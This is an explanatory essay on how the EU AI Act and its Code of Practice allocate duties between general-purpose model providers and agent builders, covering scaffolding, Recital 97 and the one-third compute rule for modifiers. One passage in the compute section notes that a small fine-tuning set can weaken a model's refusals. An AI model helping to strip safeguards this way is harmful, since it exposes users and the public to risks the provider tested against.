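# What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require of general-purpose model providers when their models run agents

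## Who answers for what when an agent runs on someone else's model?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until 2028. Most of it follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, banning a few uses of AI, imposing heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk, and imposing few or none on most others. Late in the negotiations, lawmakers added separate rules for the large models that many different products run on (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The Act applies to any company that places an AI system or one of these models on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

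AI agents fall under both sets of rules. In a typical agent, one company trained the model, and another wrote the software around it and sells that software under its own name. Each company has its own duties under the Act, and to "answer for" something here means to owe such a duty, mostly to regulators. Other law, such as contract law or the revised Product Liability Directive, determines whether a customer gets money back after an agent's mistake. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) discusses several EU laws, including that directive, alongside the Act.

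A hypothetical small firm sells a travel-booking agent. It has not trained a model but pays a large AI laboratory to use one that is among the most capable on the market. The model is closed, meaning that the laboratory keeps its weights (the numbers that training produced) to itself. The firm's software sends text to the laboratory's servers and gets text back through an interface called an API. The firm has added a browser that the agent can steer, a payment tool with access to the customer's card, and a memory of earlier trips.

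A customer asks for a weekend in Porto in May for under 400 euros. The firm's software sends the model this request, the firm's own instructions and a list of the tools. The model replies with a request to open a web page, and the software opens it and sends back the contents. This repeats for perhaps thirty rounds, until the model calls the payment tool and the software pays. Suppose the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month. The laboratory's model picked the flight, and the firm's software let the payment through without asking anyone to approve it.

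### The parts and the companies

The Act defines most of the legal terms in a single list, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces. Point 63 defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems. The list does not define "AI model" itself, so lawmakers left part of this definition open. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

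Providers of some of these models have extra duties because of what the models can do. Point 64 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Point 65 defines systemic risk as risk specific to those capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and that can spread at scale along the value chain. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps), according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code of Practice. A model in this class is called a "systemic-risk model" here, and the laboratory's model in the travel case is one.

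Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. In practice, a system is usually a model plus at least one other component, often just a user interface.

The Act does not define "agent." Nannini and colleagues say this was deliberate, because the legislature regulated systems by their function to avoid rewriting the definitions whenever the technology changed. Gardhouse and colleagues say lawmakers passed the Act before agents came into wide use. Both explanations can be true. Writers on the subject use the word in roughly the same way, to mean an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as calling tools, with limited human involvement. Nannini and colleagues single out the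 use of external tools as the feature that most clearly separates an agent from a language model on its own. They also go through the Act's definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) phrase by phrase and find that an agent satisfies all of it. The words about influencing environments fit an agent better than a chatbot, since an agent can send an email or make a payment itself.

Engineers call the software that turns a model into an agent "scaffolding". It consists of the prompts, the loop that calls the model repeatedly, the memory, and the tool connections and their permissions. The Act has no term for scaffolding, and it is not obvious which company must answer for it.

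Article 3(3) defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, for money or for free. The laboratory is a model provider. The travel firm is the provider of an AI system and, because that system has a model built into it, also a "downstream provider" under Article 3(68). Where the system is an agent, "agent builder" is a plainer name for the same role. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A company that subscribes to the firm's agent for its sales staff is a deployer. A family booking a holiday with it is not, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

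Article 3(68) also covers a company that builds a system on its own model. A lab that sells its own AI travel agent is both the model provider and the agent builder, so it has both sets of duties. The small firm's case is harder because one company knows the model and another controls the agent.

### Two tracks of duties

Chapter V of the Act contains the duties on models. Article 53 sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose model (European Commission, *Article 53*, text as of July 2026). The provider must keep technical documentation ready for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers. It must give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law, and it must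 publish a summary of the content it used to train the model. Providers that release a model openly, under a free licence and with the weights, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is a systemic-risk model.

Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties under *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from the model's development, placing on the market, and use. Much of the provider's responsibility for agents comes from the inclusion of use, because running agents is now one of the main ways people use models.

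The other track covers AI systems, and its rules depend almost entirely on what the system is for. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, no matter who engages in them. Article 50 requires transparency from systems that interact with people or generate content. The heaviest duties, in Chapter III, apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, or if its provider intends it for one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include education and the administration of justice.

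Nannini and colleagues show that the AI Act's requirements for an agent depend heavily on its use. In their classification, a customer-service agent that looks up orders and processes refunds normally triggers only Article 50, while an agent that screens CVs and ranks applicants is high-risk and falls under the whole of Chapter III. Most agents share the same basic design, a language model calling tools, so these two could run on the same model and much the same software. They are classified differently because of the field they work in, the actions they take and the people whose rights they affect.

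The travel agent is closest to the customer-service case. None of the eight high-risk areas covers holiday bookings, so the firm has to do little more than respect the prohibitions and make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. If the firm then reuses its software to shortlist applicants for hotel jobs, it takes on many more duties, but the laboratory's Chapter V duties stay the same.

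An agent built on another company's model thus contains what Nannini and colleagues call two distinct regulatory objects. Whether this arrangement works depends on what information the companies share, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that they share enough. The model provider usually has the expertise and the money, while the agent builder and the deployer know the setting. Some risks appear only when a particular model is used with particular tools in a particular environment, and the model provider cannot foresee all of them. In the travel case, the laboratory may never have seen the payment tool, and the firm cannot inspect the model to find out how often it confuses dates.

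### The Commission's view of agents

The European Commission addresses agents in a short answer on its help pages for the Act, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. It writes that people use the word inconsistently but broadly agree that an agent takes in input from its environment and acts on it, for instance by issuing function calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. An agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose AI model, and it will count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Act's definitions of system and model therefore cover agents without a separate category, and the rules for both apply.

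Under this answer, a company cannot escape the Act by arguing that its product is an agent and therefore neither a system nor a model. The answer is less helpful on where the model ends and the system begins. The Commission concedes that it can hardly be more precise than "typically", because so many different things are called agents. Nannini and colleagues take the stricter view that an agent is always a system with a model inside it, and never a model. Theirs is the cleaner reading of Article 3, though both readings give the same result for the travel firm.

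The Commission says it may consider a model's autonomy and tool use when deciding whether to designate it as a systemic-risk model, and that the risk management duties for such models extend to their use in agents. The provider of such a model therefore has some responsibility for the agents its customers build with it.

In its answer on agents, the Commission calls its considerations "only preliminary at this stage". Nannini and colleagues quoted the same caveat in April 2026, when they found no guidance from the AI Office specifically on agents. The Commission seems to have revised the answer since then and kept the caveat, because the answer now gives the new starting dates for the high-risk rules set by the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that has amended the Act since 27 July 2026. The Commission has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating the safety and security of agents,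 which suggests that it expects to add more.

### Which texts bind

The texts that come up in this field differ a good deal in legal force. The Act is law, so it binds the laboratory and the travel firm whether or not either has signed anything.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission explains how it interprets the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including which models count, which of them carry systemic risk, and who their provider is. It says that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a model provider only in exceptional cases. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means. But the Commission also enforces these rules, so a provider that ignores its interpretation risks enforcement action.

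The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and are open to all model providers. Its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That page lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it must show compliance on transparency and copyright another way. The travel firm cannot sign as an agent builder, because the Code is for model providers.

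*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) limits its safety chapter to models, as opposed to AI systems. But the chapter's recitals add that a provider's risk assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture and other software into which the model may be integrated. For an agent, the assessment should therefore cover the scaffolding.

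Sources disagree about what a signatory gains by complying with the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues write that compliance provides a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote in the month the Code came out that it does not. The phrase is a technical term from EU product law. A company that has the presumption can point to the standard it followed, and the authority must then show that the company broke the law anyway. Without the presumption, the company has evidence, possibly very good evidence, but whether it complied with the Act remains open.

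The answer is in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which use nearly identical words. A model provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, meaning a technical standard that a European standards body has adopted at the Commission's request. Complying with a harmonised standard gives the provider a presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the duties in question. A provider that follows neither has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Only harmonised standards give this presumption, so DLA Piper is right and Gardhouse and colleagues are mistaken, though little in their wider argument depends on this point.

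The Code's first objective states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), later described codes of practice as having limited legal effect and stated that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". (The recital refers to Article 54(2) but evidently means 55(2).) The same regulation removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. Article 53(4) of the AI Act still mentions an "approved" code, a leftover from the earlier text, but the recital makes clear that providers can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate.

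A presumption of conformity for model providers does not seem close either. The draft harmonised standards that Nannini and colleagues examine cover high-risk AI systems, so they would help some agent builders but not model providers.

Signing the Code still helps a provider, because the Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, which makes supervision more predictable and reduces paperwork. But even if the laboratory has signed and has tested its model with browsers and payment tools as the safety chapter describes, the AI Office could conclude that Article 55 required more.

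### When the duties apply

The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the Digital Omnibus into account.

- 2 August 2025: the duties of model providers under Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission can enforce those duties, with fines if need be. The transparency rules of Article 50 begin to apply to AI systems.
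- 2 August 2027: models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply.
- 2 December 2027: the high-risk rules begin to apply to the uses in Annex III. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- 2 August 2028: the high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

In December 2026, the laboratory's duties are in force and enforceable, at least for models released since August 2025. The travel firm already has to comply with Articles 5 and 50. A firm that sells a recruitment agent on the same model has another year before its high-risk duties begin, and possibly longer. Article 111(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities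 have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Agent builders change their products often, and switching to a new model or connecting new tools may well end the exemption.

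## Does the scaffolding belong to the model provider or the agent builder?

Recital 97 comes closest to drawing a line between model and system in the Act. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They are not binding by themselves, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles. *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* states that models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". They become systems when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

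On that test, almost all scaffolding is part of the system rather than the model. The travel firm added a loop, a memory, a browser and a payment tool to a model, and each is a further component. As the system's provider, the firm is responsible for all of it.

The Act is less clear about what lies between a bare model and a finished product. Recital 97 lists APIs among the ways of placing a model on the market, alongside libraries, downloads and physical copies. A model therefore evidently does not become a system just because customers reach it through an API, even though an API is an interface in the ordinary sense. The recital does not cover the case where the provider's servers also run a browser for the model but there is still no screen for a person to use. Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that the law should treat agents as AI systems,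 but they write that the Act leaves open whether additions that fall short of a deployable system still belong to the model.

Under the recital, when a company builds its own model into its own system, the duties for models "should continue to apply in addition to those for AI systems". A laboratory that sells an AI travel agent built on its own model therefore cannot count its work on the model as compliance for the agent, or vice versa.

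### Where the model ends

Because the Act does not define "AI model", Hacker and Holweg borrow a definition from computer science. In a standard textbook, a model is y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output and θ is the parameters set in training. In the travel agent, x is the text that the firm's software sends in each round: the customer's request, the firm's instructions, the list of tools and the web pages it has fetched. The output y might be a request to open another page. The scaffolding assembles x and acts on y, perhaps thirty times, while f and θ stay the same. Under this definition, none of the scaffolding is part of the model.

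The wording of Article 3 is consistent with this. Hacker and Holweg observe that a company can place either a model or a system on the market, but it can put only a system into service, and only a system has a deployer. An agent that is booking flights is in service and somebody is using it, so it fits the Act's language for systems.

They apply the definition to retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. It works so closely with the model that one could take it for part of the model, but they classify it as a system component, for two reasons. It leaves the weights alone. And if it did count as part of the model, a company that merely added or swapped a document search could find itself a model provider with Chapter V duties, which they do not believe the legislature intended. Both reasons apply equally to a loop,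 a memory or a payment tool. (Retraining the model is another matter, because it does change the weights.)

The second reason is stronger. The Court of Justice does not have to adopt a textbook's definition of a model, but it would have to think hard before turning thousands of small software firms into model providers. The first reason is also weakened by the Code's safety chapter, which uses the word "model" more loosely.

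### What the safety chapter adds

In recital (b), Samwald and colleagues ask signatories to consider the foreseeable software around a model and the computing resources available while it runs. They say both influence the model's effects, for instance by making safeguards more or less effective. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that content filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and much less well when harm builds up over an agent's long sequence of actions with several tools. A laboratory that tested its filters only in a chat window would not learn how well they work in an agent.

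The chapter's glossary also lists "versions with access to different tools" among the versions of the same model, alongside versions with different fine-tuning or safeguards. In risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. So if the laboratory offers the same weights with and without a browser, it has two versions of one model to consider, whereas the textbook definition would treat the browser as separate from the model.

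Some other passages also cover things outside the model's weights. Before release, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report on the model's systemic risks and safeguards. The report must include the system prompt, which contains the instructions the model receives before a user's first message. The chapter also lists filters on the model's inputs and outputs as possible safety measures for a model, though they are separate software.

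This is limited evidence. The definitions in Article 3 override the glossary where the two conflict, but that does not help much here because Article 3 does not define "AI model". The phrase "with access to" matters more, since a model with access to a browser is still distinct from the browser. The glossary can be read as requiring the laboratory to examine how its model behaves with a browser attached, without making the browser part of the model. That reading fits better with a chapter that begins by excluding systems.

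### Owning scaffolding and having to consider it

In this section, a company owns scaffolding if it is responsible for its design and its compliance with the Act. A company has to consider scaffolding if it must take the scaffolding into account when assessing its model's risks. The travel firm owns its payment tool, while the laboratory has to consider that customers will connect payment tools to its model. Neither the Act nor the Code uses these terms, so the distinction is useful only if it matches what the texts require.

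The scaffolding mostly belongs to the agent builder. The Code's safety chapter limits several of the model provider's duties to what it knows or can foresee, and those limits would be hard to justify if the provider owned the scaffolding and so knew how it worked. Under Measure 10.1, a provider that signs the Code keeps a detailed description of how its model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". Under Measure 7.3, it explains in the Model Report its uncertainties and assumptions about how others will integrate the model. When it tests with scaffolding like its customers', it draws on planned integrations and on those it knows of for similar models.

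The remedies also apply to the signatory's own model. If a signatory finds a systemic risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to hold the model back, restrict it through licences or usage rules, withdraw it, or add safeguards and assess it again. No measure in the chapter obliges it to redesign another company's agent. Measure 5.1 comes closest, because its examples of safety measures include offering tools for others to use and techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents, such as ways to identify models and monitor incidents. These are only examples, so a signatory can choose other measures.

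The distinction is less clear when the laboratory supplies part of the scaffolding itself. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reason to think that something, such as access to additional tools, has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately and offers the changed model on the market, it must first complete the update and a full risk assessment. When the laboratory built and enabled the tool, these duties are hard to distinguish from responsibility for the tool itself, at least for systemic risk.

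The duty to consider scaffolding is also limited to providers of systemic-risk models, and to systemic risks. In the travel case, the agent bought a ticket for the wrong month, and the firm's payment tool processed the purchase without requiring confirmation. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness, but only of high-risk systems, and a travel-booking agent is not one. The laboratory has to consider payment tools only as far as they bear on dangers like large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over the model, and a wasted fare is far less serious. So the Act names a responsible provider for every part of this agent, but gives neither company a duty to prevent this mistake.

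### Four ways to put an agent together

The laboratory, meaning the company that trained the model, may supply anything from the bare model to the whole agent. The table shows four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who provides the model | Who provides the system | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare API, with the builder's own loop and tools | Laboratory | Agent builder | How much of the builder's scaffolding the laboratory must foresee |
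| API with tools that the laboratory hosts | Laboratory | Agent builder | Whether a hosted tool is part of the model, a component of the builder's system, or both |
| The laboratory's agent toolkit inside the builder's product | Laboratory | Agent builder, for the finished agent | Whether model and toolkit together are already a system, which would make the laboratory a system provider too |
| The laboratory's own finished agent | Laboratory | Laboratory | Which parts fall under the model duties and which under the system duties |

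The travel firm's original setup is the first arrangement, where it is clear who owns the scaffolding. It is less clear what counts as foreseeable. Any laboratory can foresee that customers will connect a browser or a means of payment, but not that one of them will let purchases through without approval and store past trips in a format that makes dates easy to confuse. Laboratories also have an incentive to learn little about their customers' agents, because they then have less to describe under Measure 10.1. The duty to state their assumptions in the Model Report works against this incentive, because the AI Office can ask why those assumptions contain so little detail.

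Now suppose the firm replaces its own browser with one that runs on the laboratory's servers. The laboratory decides which sites the browser blocks and can change them overnight, and the firm cannot inspect the browser. The textbook definition places the browser outside the model, but the glossary treats the model with the browser as one of the model's versions. The most workable answer is to count the browser twice. On this reading, the laboratory must assess it, and keep assessing it, as part of what the model can do, while for the firm it is a component of the system sold under the firm's name. If the firm later turned the agent into a recruitment tool, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements for a system that included a browser it did not build. Nothing in recital 97 or the Code rules out this double counting, but it remains uncertain because the Commission's answer on agents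 does not address hosted tools.

In the third arrangement, the laboratory publishes a toolkit with code for a ready-made loop, memory and tool connections, and the builder adapts it and puts it into a product. A toolkit without a model cannot infer anything, so by itself it would not meet the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). It might once it runs on the laboratory's model. The combination could then be a "general-purpose AI system", which Article 3(66) defines as a system that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes, either directly or inside other systems. If it qualifies, the laboratory provides a system that the builder integrates into another one. Hacker and Holweg consider the label largely theoretical because the Act attaches hardly any extra duties to it, so whether the combination qualifies matters less than one might expect. The laboratory would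 also find it hard to argue that it could not foresee the use of scaffolding it wrote itself.

A model provider that sells the finished agent also owns the scaffolding, so it must consider both the model and the scaffolding, under different chapters of the Act. Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice reflects this by requiring a signatory that provides or deploys systems containing its own model to monitor the model as part of those systems.

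CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank that works on regulation, argues for "value-chain neutrality", meaning that AI rules should not favour one way of dividing up the work over another unless a higher goal such as accountability justifies it. The Act meets this standard reasonably well on who owns the scaffolding, since every row of the table has a system provider. It is less neutral on how closely the laboratory has to consider the scaffolding. The laboratory's duties depend on what it knows and can foresee, and it knows more about the scaffolding with each step down the table. It should therefore examine the same loop and tools more closely when it made them than when a customer did.

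### Three positions on who should answer for agents

The European Commission has not said whether scaffolding belongs to the model provider or the agent builder. Its answer on agents applies the rules for systems and for models side by side. It also refers to the "tool use of the model", as if tool use were a property of the model, though a model can only output a request for a tool, which other software has to run. The parts of the Code that the Commission cites on agents concern the model's capabilities, its access to tools, the conditions for testing it and possible safeguards. Under all of them, the model provider is expected to consider scaffolding, but none makes the provider responsible for a customer's design. This is consistent with the distinction drawn above, but the Commission has not endorsed that distinction.

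Staes-Polet (2025) presented research by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, in the talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*. He described agents as general-purpose models with scaffolding added on top, and concluded that they can be analysed through both model regulation and system regulation. He argued that Chapter V covers agents that a model provider builds itself and agents that others build on its model, such as AutoGPT, a program that runs a language model in a loop. In his view, model providers carry particular responsibility because they have the expertise and the money, and they need to be "held liable" for such downstream uses. That goes further than the Act, because Chapter V gives providers duties towards regulators and the companies that build on their models but does not make them liable for whatever a customer's agent does.

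What counts as scaffolding also varies between sources. Staes-Polet includes chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The Code treats those steps as something the model produces. In it, Samwald and colleagues refer to the chains-of-thought "of the model version(s)" and want outside evaluators to have access to them.

Gardhouse and colleagues build on this work, but two of the three are themselves at The Future Society, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They describe agents as composite systems to which several layers of the Act can apply at once. They would leave some risks to the model provider, such as the model reproducing sensitive training data, because fixing the problem once in the model is more reliable than expecting every builder to add a safeguard. For risks that depend on the tools and the setting, they want risk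 management to continue after the agent is in use.

They illustrate the problem with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. In a second round, with better models, better oversight tools and another agent acting as chief executive, the business in Anthropic's offices did much better. The same system then moved to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. We can't tell from the first two rounds whether the model or the scaffolding made the difference, since both had changed. But the system at the newspaper was the same, and new surroundings with new customers were enough to undo the improvement. If a company can fail to predict how an agent it has tried in its own offices will behave elsewhere, it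 will foresee even less about agents that strangers build.

Much therefore depends on the word "foreseeable" in recital (b), and nobody has said how far it extends. In *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse asks what a model provider's risk assessment must contain when it considers foreseeable integration into agents. Gardhouse also describes harms that arise between agents when no single model output is harmful. The Code recognises such risks but gives no guidance on how to mitigate them or whether model providers are responsible for them.

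Like Nannini and colleagues, Hacker and Holweg hold that an agent is a system, because it has an interface, runs in a specific environment and uses outside tools and data, none of which is true of a set of weights. They also address the possible objection that Article 3(1) does not mention actions among its examples of a system's outputs. They reply that the list is open, and that an agent's actions follow from text or numbers the model has produced anyway. This seems right, and it would be odd if software stopped counting as an AI system because it could do more.

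Hacker and Holweg call for a "fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer". Orchestration means coordinating several agents by splitting up a task, passing each part to a suitable agent, sharing information among them, checking the results and stopping for human approval where the stakes are high. One company may design the orchestration while several others supply the models. An orchestrating agent can spread an error through a whole group of agents more easily than a single agent can.

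Hacker and Holweg examine a new legal category, the "GPAI agent", for base agents that many companies build on, much as they build on models today. The category would give whoever assembled the agent duties similar to those in Articles 53 and 55. Hacker and Holweg see several strong arguments for it. Dealing with a risk once, at the source, costs less than having every customer deal with it. Scaffolding can also create risks of its own, since it determines how the model uses tools and memory and where its autonomy stops. Finally, some uses of these agents are not high-risk under the Act; their example is an agent that writes security updates and installs them on laptops around the world.

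However, they argue that an agent mostly uses abilities the model already has, and that Article 55 requires the model provider to foresee and mitigate the resulting risks. They add that more duties would burden the small companies that build agents, and that other EU laws on cybersecurity and product liability address some of the risks. They conclude that reform is not urgent for now, and that base agents of this kind are still more theoretical than established.

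That conclusion is much milder than a "fundamental shift". The changes they propose are mainly on the system side. They want stricter rules on human oversight of high-risk agents, clearer rules on who becomes the provider of such an agent, and a duty on model providers to help. For orchestration, they rely on the model provider's duties under Article 55, but it is uncertain how far those duties extend to agents.

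Hacker and Holweg's main argument against the new category also fails in a case they raise themselves. Article 55 applies only to systemic-risk models, but a builder can assemble a capable agent from smaller models below the 10^25 line, or even below 10^23 operations, the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. They suggest that the builder might then become a model provider in some cases, but concede that this is unclear until the Court of Justice rules. Otherwise, the scaffolding belongs to the builder and nobody has to consider it for systemic risk. They note that this gap grows as small models improve.

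## When does an agent builder become a model provider?

An agent builder can become a model provider without training a model from scratch if it retrains another company's model so heavily that the result counts as a new one, or if it sells an agent in the EU that runs on a model that its developer has kept off the EU market. Both cases are rare, and neither depends on how much scaffolding the builder adds.

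Recital 97 of the Act mentions that companies may turn a model into a new one by modifying or fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). But the Act does not address who must then comply, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The working rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

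### The one-third rule

Under paragraph 62 of the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Paragraph 63 adds an "indicative criterion" that is easier to check, which is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetical operations) used to train the original model.

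It is unclear how strictly to apply the "indicative" threshold. The law firm CMS calls it a rule of thumb in *General-purpose AI models*, and its example of a builder that becomes a provider both crosses the threshold and materially changes the model. On its help pages, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, which comes closer to treating the threshold as the test itself. DLA Piper's lawyers say the test lacks specificity in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

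The hard case is a modification that uses little compute but changes the model a lot. When the question is whether a model is general-purpose, the guidelines allow exceptions to the compute criterion in both directions, but they contain no matching paragraph for modifiers. Since paragraph 62 sets the actual test, the Commission could probably still treat a builder who makes such a modification as a provider, but nothing it has published suggests that it plans to.

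The rule seems to have stayed the same since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update from July 2026, gives two later dates for the guidelines, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026, but the criteria it describes match the 2025 text. In May 2026 the Commission's page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed only the version of 18 July 2025, which rules out the April date. The July 2026 date is exactly a year off and looks like a mistake.

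The one-third compute threshold applies only to downstream actors, not to the model's original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the guidelines keep the figure from the April 2025 working paper but state this limit explicitly. If the original provider spends half as much compute again on teaching its model to use tools, it still has the same model and the same continuing duties.

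### Working the numbers

Suppose the laboratory trained its model with 5×10^25 operations, so the one-third threshold is about 1.7×10^25. The travel firm finds that the model sometimes sends badly formed requests to the payment tool, so it fine-tunes the model on examples of correct ones, using 10^22 operations. That is 0.02% of the original compute, and the firm would have to use about 1,700 times as much to reach the threshold.

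The guidelines also give a formula for the training compute of many language models, which is roughly C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves P unchanged, so the builder crosses the threshold if it trains the model on more than about a third as many tokens as the developer did. If the laboratory's model has 200 billion parameters, its original training took about 42 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 14 trillion, and the firm used about 8 billion.

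If a builder cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute the general threshold for the model's class, which is 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

| Original model | Line for the builder | Fine-tuning run of 10^22 as a share of that line |
|---|---|---|
| Known, 5×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 | 0.06% |
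| Unknown, systemic-risk model | 3.3×10^24 | 0.3% |
| Unknown, other general-purpose model | 3.3×10^22 | 30% |

The firm's run stays below all three thresholds, but not knowing the original model's training compute can lower the threshold a builder has to use. For a model trained with 9×10^24 operations, the actual threshold is 3×10^24. A builder that cannot find out the training compute has to use 3.3×10^22, which is about ninety times lower. Anyone planning a large training run therefore has good reason to ask the developer for the number.

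The compute a builder must count also depends on the original model. For a systemic-risk model, it includes the compute spent on generating training data that is not publicly accessible, even data the builder later discards. A common way to improve an agent is to let it attempt a task many times and train it on the successful attempts. If the firm generates a hundred bookings and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all hundred. It can leave out the compute it spends on evaluations or on training a separate model to score the attempts. For other models, the builder counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. In either case, the estimate needs to be accurate only to within 30%.

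All this assumes that the firm modifies the model. With a closed model, the firm would normally upload its examples and the laboratory would run the training on its own servers. The European Commission wants to decide case by case who the modifier is, and a footnote in its guidelines says that control over the weights may be an important factor, giving fine-tuning through an API as the example. Here the laboratory keeps the weights, which favours treating it as the modifier. If it is the modifier, the tuned model would be another stage of the laboratory's own model, and the firm would not become a provider however much training it paid for.

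### Why scaffolding does not count

Training compute is the compute a company uses to change a model's parameters. The firm's prompts, retrieved web pages, memory and payment tool do not change the parameters, so they use no training compute. Running an agent for thirty rounds per booking may take a lot of compute, but it is not training.

The firm could therefore replace every prompt, add a shell in which the agent runs its own code, and remove the last step where a human approves payments, and none of this would count under the one-third rule. Yet these changes would affect the agent's behaviour far more than the fine-tuning run that used 10^22 operations.

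The guidelines do not mention prompts, retrieval or tools when they define training compute, so this is an inference from the definition. Providers should also generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, according to the guidelines. That instruction explains a recital about work done before deployment, such as pre-training and fine-tuning, so it probably does not cover connecting a browser, even though a browser makes a model more capable. If a regulator did count that compute, the amount would be tiny.

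A better argument for including scaffolding would start from the "significant change" in capabilities in paragraph 62, which does not depend on compute. That argument works only if connecting a tool modifies the model at all. The Code's glossary gives this some support, because it treats versions with different tools as versions of one model, but most readings of the Act treat tools as part of the system rather than the model.

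### Is compute the right measure?

The Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It is a worse proxy for changes in risk, which it can overstate or understate.

A builder may need only a small set of examples to weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Training the 200-billion-parameter model on ten thousand examples of a thousand tokens each takes about 1.2×10^19 operations, or roughly 0.00002% of the original compute. The resulting agent could be far more dangerous than the one the laboratory tested. Another builder might use 2×10^25 operations to train the same model on legal and medical texts in several European languages. That builder crosses the threshold, although its model may be no more dangerous than before.

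The Commission uses compute mostly for practical reasons. Many companies have to work out whether they are model providers, and the Commission wants a simple test for them. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily. The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original compute, rather than a fixed amount, because the same fine-tuning data takes more compute on a larger model. Companies that modify larger models would therefore reach a fixed threshold with less data.

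It also argues that a modification above the threshold is large enough to justify each duty it triggers. Documenting the changes is justified because they may matter to authorities and other builders. The copyright duties make sense because the builder has probably used a lot of new data. For systemic-risk models, the Commission considers that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification of this size changes the risk.

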